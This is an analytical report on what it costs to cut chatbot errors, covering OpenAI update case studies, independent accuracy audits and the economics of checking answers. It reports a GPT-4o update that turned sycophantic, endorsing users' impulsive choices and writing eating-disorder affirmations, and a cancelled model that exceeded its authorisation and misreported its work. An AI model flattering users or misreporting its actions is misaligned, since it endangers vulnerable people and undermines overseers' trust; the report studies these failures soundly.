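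None of these figures gives the cost per error removed. The simulated releases could supply half of the calculation, since they estimate how often a harmful reply would occur in ordinary use before and after a change. The other half is the cost of the change, which can't be worked out from OpenAI's published results. For example, disallowed mental health answers were forecast to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. If ChatGPT gave 100 million replies a day, a number chosen only for illustration, this would prevent 10,000 such answers a day, or 900,000 over three months. Each avoided answer would have cost about $1.10 if the improvement cost $1 million, or about $110 if it cost $100 million.

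## Case reports of single repairs and their side effects

OpenAI has described a few of its updates in enough detail to trace a repair from the original fault to its consequences. Fixing one behaviour of a model can make another worse, and this loss is part of the marginal cost even though it doesn't appear in any budget.

Case reports are weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI wrote about these updates because users had complained or because it had a success to announce, so they are not typical of all updates. OpenAI also evaluated the updates itself. It published no results from a control group of similar users who kept the old version over the same period, so other changes may explain part of any difference.

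### GPT-4o and flattery, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o meant to make its default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

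OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.4 and 0.8. If user approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the rewards are:

honest answer: 0.8 − 0.4*w*

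flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.2*w*

Training favours the honest answer as long as *w*, the weight of user approval, is below one-third. If three changes each add 0.15 to *w*, any two bring it only to 0.30, but all three bring it to 0.45, and training then favours flattery. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would approve all three.

When OpenAI tested the combined update, scores on its test datasets generally looked fine. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it, though the company has not published how much better it scored with them. The trial was not an independent check, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just used as a reward, and a model trained to please users will do well on those measures. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery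 that could have confirmed this, and it released the update.

After the release, the model endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Another user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae.

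Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The repair was quick because a working older version existed, but restoring it also undid whatever else the update had improved. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process, which makes every later update a little more expensive to check.

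Making the model less flattering also had a side effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users found it colder. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the release. The share of negative posts in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), and some users described the change as losing a companion. About 15% of the posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health. A test for flattery would have shown the improvement but missed these reactions. However, people who post in such a forum are probably more attached to ChatGPT than most users, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than tone.

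### GPT-5 and users in distress, October 2025

A chatbot can harm people in a mental health crisis by agreeing with them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model should respond kindly without confirming the belief. Earlier models often responded poorly in such conversations and in those about suicide or emotional dependence on the chatbot.

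More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI improve these answers by writing ideal responses, analysing the models' replies and rating their safety. OpenAI put the results into detailed guidelines and used them in post-training. It also redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and expanded access to crisis hotlines. OpenAI released the new version of GPT-5 on October 3.

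OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that answers fell short of the guidelines 65% to 80% less often. This estimate comes from real conversations and uses the version of August 15 as its baseline. OpenAI also ran automatic tests on more than 1,000 challenging conversations in each area, and had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o:

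| Area | Fewer faulty answers in real use | Answers that met the guidelines in automatic tests | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

In the automatic tests, the share of faulty answers fell by 89% for psychosis and mania but by only 61% for suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had worked on for longer. The test prompts, rather than diminishing proportional returns, probably explain much of this difference. OpenAI had built the new tests from its existing models' failures, which exaggerates the next model's improvement, and in real use the estimated reduction was 65% in both areas.

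The clinicians' figures are lower partly because they compare the new model with a different baseline model. Disagreement among the clinicians may also have lowered the figures. Two clinicians gave an answer the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If their disagreements came from random mistakes, each clinician would be wrong about 15% of the time. A true fall in undesired answers from 50% to 10% (an 80% reduction) would then appear as a fall from 50% to 22% (about 55%). Some of the disagreement may instead reflect differences of professional opinion, which better measurement would not remove.

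OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment, with some overlap among the groups. With the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April, that would be about 350,000, 750,000 and 750,000 people, respectively.

Only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which makes the improvement in real use hard to measure. At that rate, even a fairly accurate detector flags more irrelevant messages than relevant ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases, and it warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures. The 65% figure is therefore less certain than the test scores, although it is closer to what users experienced.

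OpenAI did not publish the cost of this work. If each of 170 clinicians had worked 40 hours at $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $1 million, or roughly $1.40 for each of the 750,000 people who might show signs of suicidal planning in a single week. This estimate leaves out engineers and computing, but it suggests that a repair for a very rare kind of conversation can cost little per person in a product this large.

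In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's share of correct answers on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% between the August and October versions, and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so chance alone would rarely produce a 3-point rise. The model did not abstain more often, since it answered 95% of the questions in August and 96% in October. OpenAI does not explain the decline. The update may have included other changes, so the work on distress may not have caused the extra errors.

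OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. It later developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and trained ChatGPT to detect risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. OpenAI therefore kept working on this problem after the 65% to 80% reduction, partly to maintain the gain and partly to find failures that the first tests had missed.

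### GPT-6 Luna and shorter answers, October 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna on October 7, 2026, as the model for ChatGPT's free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. On October 29, it replaced that version with one that gave shorter answers and flattered users less. The average answer to HealthBench questions shrank by 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. OpenAI published figures for what got worse, but its announcement gave no comparative results for flattery, one of the two intended improvements, as the specialist site Mixed pointed out.

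The new version had higher factual error rates on all six of OpenAI's measures, but the company showed the rates only in a chart. Infobae gives the scores for health, where higher is better:

| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
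| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The 3-point fall on MentalHealthBench, a test of answers in mental health situations, is probably not due to chance. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old score had the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, less than half the fall.

The first row understates how much content the answers lost. In its August system card, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond an average of 2,000. If the company used the same rule in October, the earlier version lost about 8.1 points for length and the later one about 5.8. Without these deductions, the scores would have been about 58.5 and 54.0, a fall of about 4.5 points, compared with the published fall of 2.2 after the adjustment.

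Shorter answers should also have made factual errors less common per response. The six measures are probably the error rates per claim and per response on the three sets of prompts that OpenAI used in August. If factual answers shrank by 12% and contained proportionally fewer claims, the error rate per claim would have had to rise by about 13% to keep the rate per response the same. The rate per response rose, so the increase per claim was probably larger. OpenAI has not explained the rise, but one possible reason is that a model trained to be brief leaves out qualifications that would have made its statements true.

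OpenAI released the update despite these results. Users of the free service still had a more accurate model than in August, but they lost part of the improvement from three weeks earlier. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much they value shorter, plainer answers, which none of the published tests measures.

### Stricter rules for users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18, for example on romantic roleplay and dangerous challenges. Its default models often broke these rules on difficult prompts. For the August 2026 models, OpenAI added safety training for conversations with teenagers and filters outside the model.

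GPT-5.6 Luna improved about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Luna's failure rate rose from 6.3% to 7.3% on emotional reliance and fell from 3.8% to 1.6% on sexual content. OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant.

Luna passed 98.4% of the prompts on sexual content, so a later update could raise the score by at most 1.6 points but could lower it by much more. A successor that passed 90% might seem acceptable to someone who looked only at its own score, but it would fail about six times as often as Luna. Developers who want to keep an earlier gain therefore have to repeat the old tests and compare the failure rates, even when an update has nothing to do with teenagers.

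The extra rules also help only if the system recognises a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT automatically puts anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 into the stricter version. But when testers from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, told ChatGPT they were 13 while using accounts registered to adults, the accounts repeatedly failed to switch, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. Better training on the teenage rules would have made no difference for those accounts.

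### How one repair interferes with another

Side effects like these arise because a language model uses the same parameters for many purposes. Suppose a developer wants to improve behaviour A. The gradient *g*ₐ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves A fastest, and *g*ᵦ does the same for behaviour B. If the developer changes the parameters by a small amount η*g*ₐ, the effect on B is approximately:

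change in B ≈ η × |*g*ₐ| × |*g*ᵦ| × cos φ

Here η is the size of the training step and φ is the angle between the two directions. If φ is less than 90°, cos φ is positive and the repair to A also improves B. At 90°, B stays the same. Above 90°, B gets worse, and a larger repair to A does more damage to B.

The GPT-5 update may have had both good and bad side effects. Its safety scores rose in 12 of the 13 categories of harmful output in OpenAI's addendum, including some with little connection to distress, such as help with nonviolent crime. Factual accuracy fell in the same update. OpenAI did not publish versions of the model with each change made separately, so it is unclear whether the work on distress caused either result.

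A developer cannot work out this angle for every behaviour that users care about, so it has to test those behaviours. If an update has an independent 5% chance of damaging each of 30 behaviours, it has a 79% chance of damaging at least one. Testing also produces false alarms, which someone has to investigate. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, 30 tests of a harmless update will produce 1.5 false alarms on average.

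OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) shows how broad such testing has become. The October system card covers subjects including harmful requests, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors, deception of users and obedience to restrictions. Three weeks later, OpenAI had to repeat at least the factual and health tests for the shorter version of Luna.

Most of this cost does not depend on how much the update improves the model. In the earlier example, detecting a 20% change in a 1% error rate cost about $14,000 with an automatic fact-checker. Thirty tests at that price would cost $420,000. That would add about 4 cents per faulty answer prevented if the update prevented 10 million of them, and $4.20 if it prevented 100,000. Combining several repairs in one update spreads the expense but makes it harder to tell which repair caused a regression, as happened with GPT-4o.

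Developers can avoid some interference by leaving the model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI did this when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and filtered content for teenagers. These measures can still have side effects, and they work only if the system recognises the conversations that need them.

Sometimes a developer decides that a model's shortfalls outweigh its gains. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, which had improved on earlier models in some respects. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model's improvements, but ChatGPT's users got none of them.

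## Independent tests of deployed systems

Outsiders can check a developer's claims by asking its products their own questions. They don't know what the developer spent, so they can't calculate the marginal cost of an improvement, but they can find out whether users would see it. Several organisations now test for false statements this way, and their results conflict. In August 2025, leading chatbots repeated false news claims almost twice as often as a year earlier. Over the following year, the best net score on a test of factual knowledge rose from 13 to 54 out of 100.

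### AA-Omniscience

The knowledge test is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The models answer from memory, without searching the web. Artificial Analysis says that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

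Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the test to penalise wrong guesses. The company publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Because the formula leaves out correct answers, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

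So a knowledgeable model can have a very bad rate. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong, for a rate of 100%. Model B answers 10 correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines 81, for a rate of 10%. The two models give almost the same number of wrong answers, but A gives nine times as many right ones. Learning can even raise a model's rate. If B learns the answers to 45 of the questions it declined, its rate doubles to 20% without any new mistakes.

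A very small model that can answer few questions correctly can also top the ranking by often declining to answer. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

The net score and the hallucination rate together reveal what a model did with all the questions. If *c* is the share of correct answers and *h* the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is *h*(1 − *c*), so:

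net score = *c* − *h*(1 − *c*)

For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, *c* is about 59%. The table uses this method to compare two leading models on version 1.1 with the model that led a year earlier on the original version. The newer scores are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early November 2026, and the older ones are from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

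| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but when it did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, between the scores of the two newer models.

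A press report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), attributes that figure to this test, but Artificial Analysis gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Voss probably attributed Argon's rate to Carbon. Voss may instead have used the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrongly, but that was about 4.6%, which is further from 4.2%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) mistakenly treats Carbon's net score of 54 as evidence that it had the lowest hallucination rate.

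Scores on this test have risen sharply. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, even the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13. The rise to 54 probably understates progress, because the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version.

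Google's gain came mainly from fewer wrong answers. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of correct answers rose by about 6 points, while that of wrong answers fell by about 36. Part of this improvement came early, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google evidently found a way to make its models withhold many wrong answers without losing right ones.

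Withholding every remaining wrong answer would raise Carbon's net score by less than 5 points. Any larger gain would have to come from the 37% of questions that it did not answer fully, which would require more factual knowledge. The theory of rare facts suggests that these remaining facts will take more resources to add, at least for a model without web search.

The main weakness of AA-Omniscience is that its rates do not show how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, because the questions are difficult and the models cannot look anything up. Developers also have a reason to prepare for it, since it makes up 15% of the company's general index of model quality. The company publishes some of the questions, which a developer could use in training. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If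 a gap opens later, it would suggest that developers have trained their models on the public questions.

### OpenAI's claims and the outside results

OpenAI's models have also improved on AA-Omniscience, but by less than on the company's own prompts. The hallucination rate fell from 60% for GPT-6 Sol to 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a relative reduction of 10%, compared with the 32% reduction OpenAI reported.

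Much of this gap comes from how Artificial Analysis defines the rate. The share of correct answers also rose by 8 points, which left fewer questions to get wrong. If GPT-6 Sol answered half of the questions correctly, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 30% to about 23%, a relative reduction of 24%. For a starting accuracy of 40% to 60%, the reduction would be 22% to 28%. On that measure, the outside test confirms most of the gain OpenAI reported.

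OpenAI's results and the independent results differ much more in level than in trend. OpenAI measured an error rate of 7.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, even on deliberately difficult prompts, compared with 54% on AA-Omniscience. The two figures are compatible because the prompts differ and the AA-Omniscience rate excludes questions the model answered correctly.

Models' knowledge also varied independently of their caution. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

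### Full Fact and answers that go out of date

AA-Omniscience uses fixed questions, so it does not show what happens when the correct answer changes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began to measure this in 2026. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, its staff describe how they asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff then compared the answers with their own reference answers and judged them on five criteria:

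- Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency covers good sources, stated uncertainty and a clear line between fact and opinion.
- Timeliness means that the information is current, or that the chatbot recognises it may be old.
- Consistency requires essentially the same answer over time and across different wordings.
- Civic responsibility covers balance on democratic questions and not spreading misinformation.

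Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented old information as current, or did not reflect changes to a policy or figure. Several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

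Outdated answers accumulate unless the developer maintains the system. If a chatbot answers a share *a* of questions correctly at release, and a share *d* of the correct answers changes each month, its accuracy after *m* months without maintenance is:

*a*(1 − *d*)ᵐ

With invented values of 90% for *a* and 2% for *d*, accuracy falls to 71% after a year. Keeping it at 90% would require updating outdated answers equal to almost 2 percentage points of accuracy every month. Web search does much of this updating automatically, but only if the system searches and identifies which page is current.

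Answers that vary from day to day also make small tests unreliable. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, at random. Someone who asks it once before an update and once afterwards will see the result change 32% of the time even if the update did nothing, with improvements and regressions equally likely. Repeating the test daily for ten weeks removes most of this noise but produces far more answers to check by hand. At 22 questions a day, that is 1,540 answers per chatbot.

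Repeating the questions does not make up for how few there are. Fact-checkers chose the 22 subjects, which are mostly British, so the results cannot give an error rate for chatbots in general. There are also no earlier results to compare these with, because this was the first round of a planned series.

Full Fact (2026) found worse results with newer claims. In August, the charity reported that several models gave misinformation about fake images, wars and supposed royal quarrels circulating online, and that they did so both before and after it published articles on the claims. Publishing a correction therefore did not reliably correct the chatbots' answers. This need not contradict the October result, because years of disputes about voter identification have produced plenty of accurate text, while a week-old rumour may have produced almost none.

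### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that catalogues false claims in the news, has tested chatbots since 2024. Its researchers prompt leading chatbots about claims from the catalogue and record whether each response repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer. The percentages from December 2024 are consistent with a total of 300 responses, 30 from each of ten chatbots.

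NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. Over that year, the share of prompts that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which quotes the audit. The December figures come from Sadeghi (2025), in *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*. For the two August rounds, the share of claims debunked follows by subtraction:

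| Round | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | Repeated it, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The share of false responses nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but the share of correct ones also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the prompts they answered, the error rate rose much less, from 26% to 35%. The entire rise in false responses could come from the 31% of prompts that the chatbots would previously have declined, if they got about 55% of those wrong and handled the rest as well as before.

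Whether this made the chatbots worse depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1 point for each false response, the average chatbot would have scored almost the same in both years, with 33 per 100 prompts in August 2024 and 30 in August 2025. In its December report, NewsGuard counts both false responses and missing answers as failures, and by that standard the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

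Web search is the other likely cause. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that since the previous August, developers had given chatbots access to the web, which made them more useful and accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation. A model without search has little to repeat about a rumour that started after its training, but search retrieves whatever people have published about it, which in the first days may be mostly the rumour itself.

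Some publishers exploit this. In one test described by The Decoder, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a claim spread by a Russian influence operation. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, had debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Search harms some systems more than others, since Claude repeated only 10% of the claims and Gemini about 17%. With 30 prompts each, those rates mean three and five false responses, too few to rank the two.

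NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) suggests some recovery, with a rate of just over 28% in January 2026 across 11 chatbots and 10 false claims. The fall from 35% could still be chance, because answers about the same claim tend to be wrong together and the claims change from round to round. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May, but the headline of its announcement doesn't give an overall rate.

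In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran a related test, using 30 questions they wrote about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The stories had all first appeared since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, while the AI summaries at the top of some search engines' results were less reliable. The questions differ from those in the regular audits, so this result can't be added to that series, but it shows that a chatbot with web access does not necessarily repeat planted stories.

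The audits' main weakness is that they are narrow. They test models on ten false claims, chosen because people are spreading them. These prompts are challenging, and most users rarely ask about such claims, so the audits are better at detecting a specific vulnerability than at measuring accuracy.

### The BBC and European Broadcasting Union studies

Two 2025 studies cover news more broadly. The BBC published the first in February, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended it in October. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged the facts, sources and context in the answers.

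*Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, published by beSpacific, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. In 20%, the problem was a major inaccuracy, such as an invented detail or outdated information. Library Learning Space reports that 31% had serious sourcing faults. The 45% can include true answers that credit the wrong source, so it is not a factual error rate.

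Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant answered the same number of questions. If Gemini had matched that average, the overall rate would have been 10 points lower. One developer could therefore improve the overall rate substantially by fixing its assistant's sourcing, without making any statement more accurate.

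The second round showed some improvement over the BBC's first, but still a high level of errors. The two rounds were too close together to show much about the returns to further work. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the October study appears to be the latest published round. Repeating journalists' judgements in 14 languages is also expensive, and newsrooms may differ on what counts as a significant problem.

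### Why the results disagree

The tests give the following directions of change:

| Test | Rounds compared | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, Google's leading models | November 2025 and November 2026 | Net score from 13 to 54 | Better |
| AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's models | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | Hallucination rate from 60% to 54% | Better |
| NewsGuard | August 2024 and August 2025 | False claims repeated in 18%, then 35% of responses | Worse |
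| NewsGuard | August 2025 and January 2026 | From 35% to just over 28% | Better, but possibly by chance |
| BBC and EBU | February and October 2025 | Some improvement | Slightly better |
| Full Fact | No earlier round | Outdated and inconsistent answers | Unknown |

The type of question accounts for much of the disagreement. Models make fewer errors when summarising a text than when recalling facts, because the text supplies the facts. Voss cites error rates on summaries of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below the rates on AA-Omniscience. News is also only part of what people ask about, and an assistant can become more accurate about medicine and law without handling rumours any better. OpenAI measured its reductions mostly on professional questions and conversations that depend on facts, so its results are compatible with no improvement on NewsGuard's prompts.

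Web access can improve or worsen results. Search roughly halved one model's errors on the difficult questions of *HalluHard*, where reliable sources usually existed. On fresh rumours the sources themselves may be false, so a developer must also pay to teach the system to judge what it finds. AA-Omniscience measures neither effect, so a developer could greatly improve its search system and give users better answers without changing its score on that test.

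Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how heavily a test penalizes wrong answers relative to abstentions. Per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but about 17 more wrong ones. Fable scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 of the credit for a correct one, and Carbon scores higher if the penalty is larger. That break-even penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.35 on the scale Kalai and colleagues proposed. OpenAI generally announces reductions in factual errors without reporting what share of questions its models answered, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for those models.

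Independent test results can describe a version that many users have already stopped using. NewsGuard's 35% figure and the EBU study both came out before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, so they cannot be used to dispute the reductions the company has announced since. NewsGuard's lists for January and May 2026 both include ChatGPT-5.2, although OpenAI introduced a newer default model in May.

Developers and outside testers also measure change over time differently. OpenAI gives an old and a new model the same prompts, which isolates the change in the model. NewsGuard chooses from claims circulating at the time, and Artificial Analysis has replaced questions that had become too easy. When a test's questions keep changing, a developer may have to keep improving a model just to maintain its score.

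## What fewer errors are worth to users and firms

A test can show that a chatbot makes fewer mistakes without showing how much its users gain. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, John D. Cook, a consultant, wrote in 2025 that the gain depends on how much harm an error does and how much effort it takes to check for one. Image generation does well on both measures, because a bad picture seldom does harm and anyone can see that it is bad. The worst tasks are those where errors are serious and hard to check for.

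### When checking can stop

Suppose a correct answer saves a user 10 minutes. Checking an answer takes 4 minutes and catches every error, and an undetected error costs 190 minutes. A user who catches an error does the task the old way and loses only the time spent checking. If a share *p* of answers is wrong, the average value per answer in minutes is:

with checking: 10(1 − *p*) − 4 = 6 − 10*p*

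without checking: 10(1 − *p*) − 190*p* = 10 − 200*p*

The two costs are equal when 190*p* = 4, or at an error rate of about 2.1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the cost of an undetected error. The user should check every answer if the error rate is above this threshold and none if it is below.

| Error rate | With checking | Without checking | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
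| 10% | 5.0 minutes | −10.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| 3% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| 1% | 5.9 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 3% is worth 0.7 minutes per answer. Cutting it further to 1% is worth another 2.3 minutes, because the user can then stop checking.

Successive halvings show the same jump:

| Change in error rate | Extra value per answer |
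|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 0.5 minutes |
| 5% to 2.5% | 0.25 minutes |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | 1.75 minutes |
| 1.25% to 0.63% | 1.25 minutes |
| 0.63% to 0.31% | 0.63 minutes |

Each further reduction in errors is therefore worth less to the user than the one before, except the reduction that crosses the threshold. A developer who stopped after the second halving of the error rate because it helped users so little would have missed the later halving that helped them most.

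The error rate below which checking is not worthwhile depends on the task. If an undetected error wastes 20 minutes, this threshold is 20%, so the user has no reason to check even at a 10% error rate. If an undetected error wastes 4,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.1%. A general chatbot's users have many different thresholds, so each improvement lets some of them stop checking, and the average value per user rises more smoothly than in the table.

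The example also assumes that checks catch every error. When checks miss some, early reductions are worth more because fewer errors go undetected. If a check misses more than about a fifth of errors, removing the first 7 percentage points is worth more in total than removing the last 2.

In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) lists what it takes to catch each kind of error in AI legal work. A free online lookup exposes an invented case, but only a careful reading shows that a real case does not support the point, and spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client. The errors that are harder to catch are also the most likely to remain, so the average remaining error becomes more expensive to find as models invent fewer cases.

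Users can also shorten a check instead of dropping it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper by an independent researcher, treats checking as a search. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). With an error rate of *q* and a threshold of *q*†, the best checking time is:

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

The sudden jump then disappears, and each halving of the error rate saves κ ln 2 minutes of checking, or about 3.5 minutes if κ is 5, until the rate reaches the threshold. Lijo also shows that a user who follows this rule lets errors through at the rate *q*† however accurate the model is, so above the threshold a better model makes the work faster but leaves just as many errors in it.

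### Making checks cheaper

In the first example, halving the time per check from 4 minutes to 2 would raise the value per answer by 2 minutes at a 10% error rate, almost three times the gain from cutting the error rate to 3%. A firm that has to check every answer may therefore benefit more from making answers easier to verify than from reducing errors.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much checking a tool's design can save. The study ran six document tasks of the kind found in financial firms on four models. It then estimated the share of output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors within 1% of all items:

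| Design | Accuracy | Output to review | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 96.2% | 100% | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and stated confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus a second pass by the model | 94.8% | 44% | 22.1 seconds |

The second design was slightly less accurate than the first but needed half as much review, because reviewers could concentrate on the items with the lowest stated confidence. Having the model recheck its own work nearly doubled the running time again and saved little further review. The study is small, and the second design exceeded the 1% limit in 3 of 20 cases and the third in 4 of 20.

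Whether it is worth reviewing only half the output depends on how much time the remaining errors waste. At 4 minutes per check, skipping 51% of the checks saves about 2 minutes per answer. But if 1% of answers contain an undetected error that wastes 190 minutes, those errors waste an average of 1.9 minutes per answer, which cancels almost all of the saving.

### Knowing the error rate

A user can safely stop checking only after learning that the error rate on their own task is below the threshold. Published rates seldom help because they come from difficult prompts or other people's questions. Lijo applies the rule used for a developer's test with no failures. At a threshold of 2.1%, a user needs to check 141 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold.

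Many users would not see 141 correct answers in a row, even from a model that was good enough. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of such a run is only about 24%. Users who found an error would need a larger sample. An update can also change the error rate, and users would then have to start testing again.

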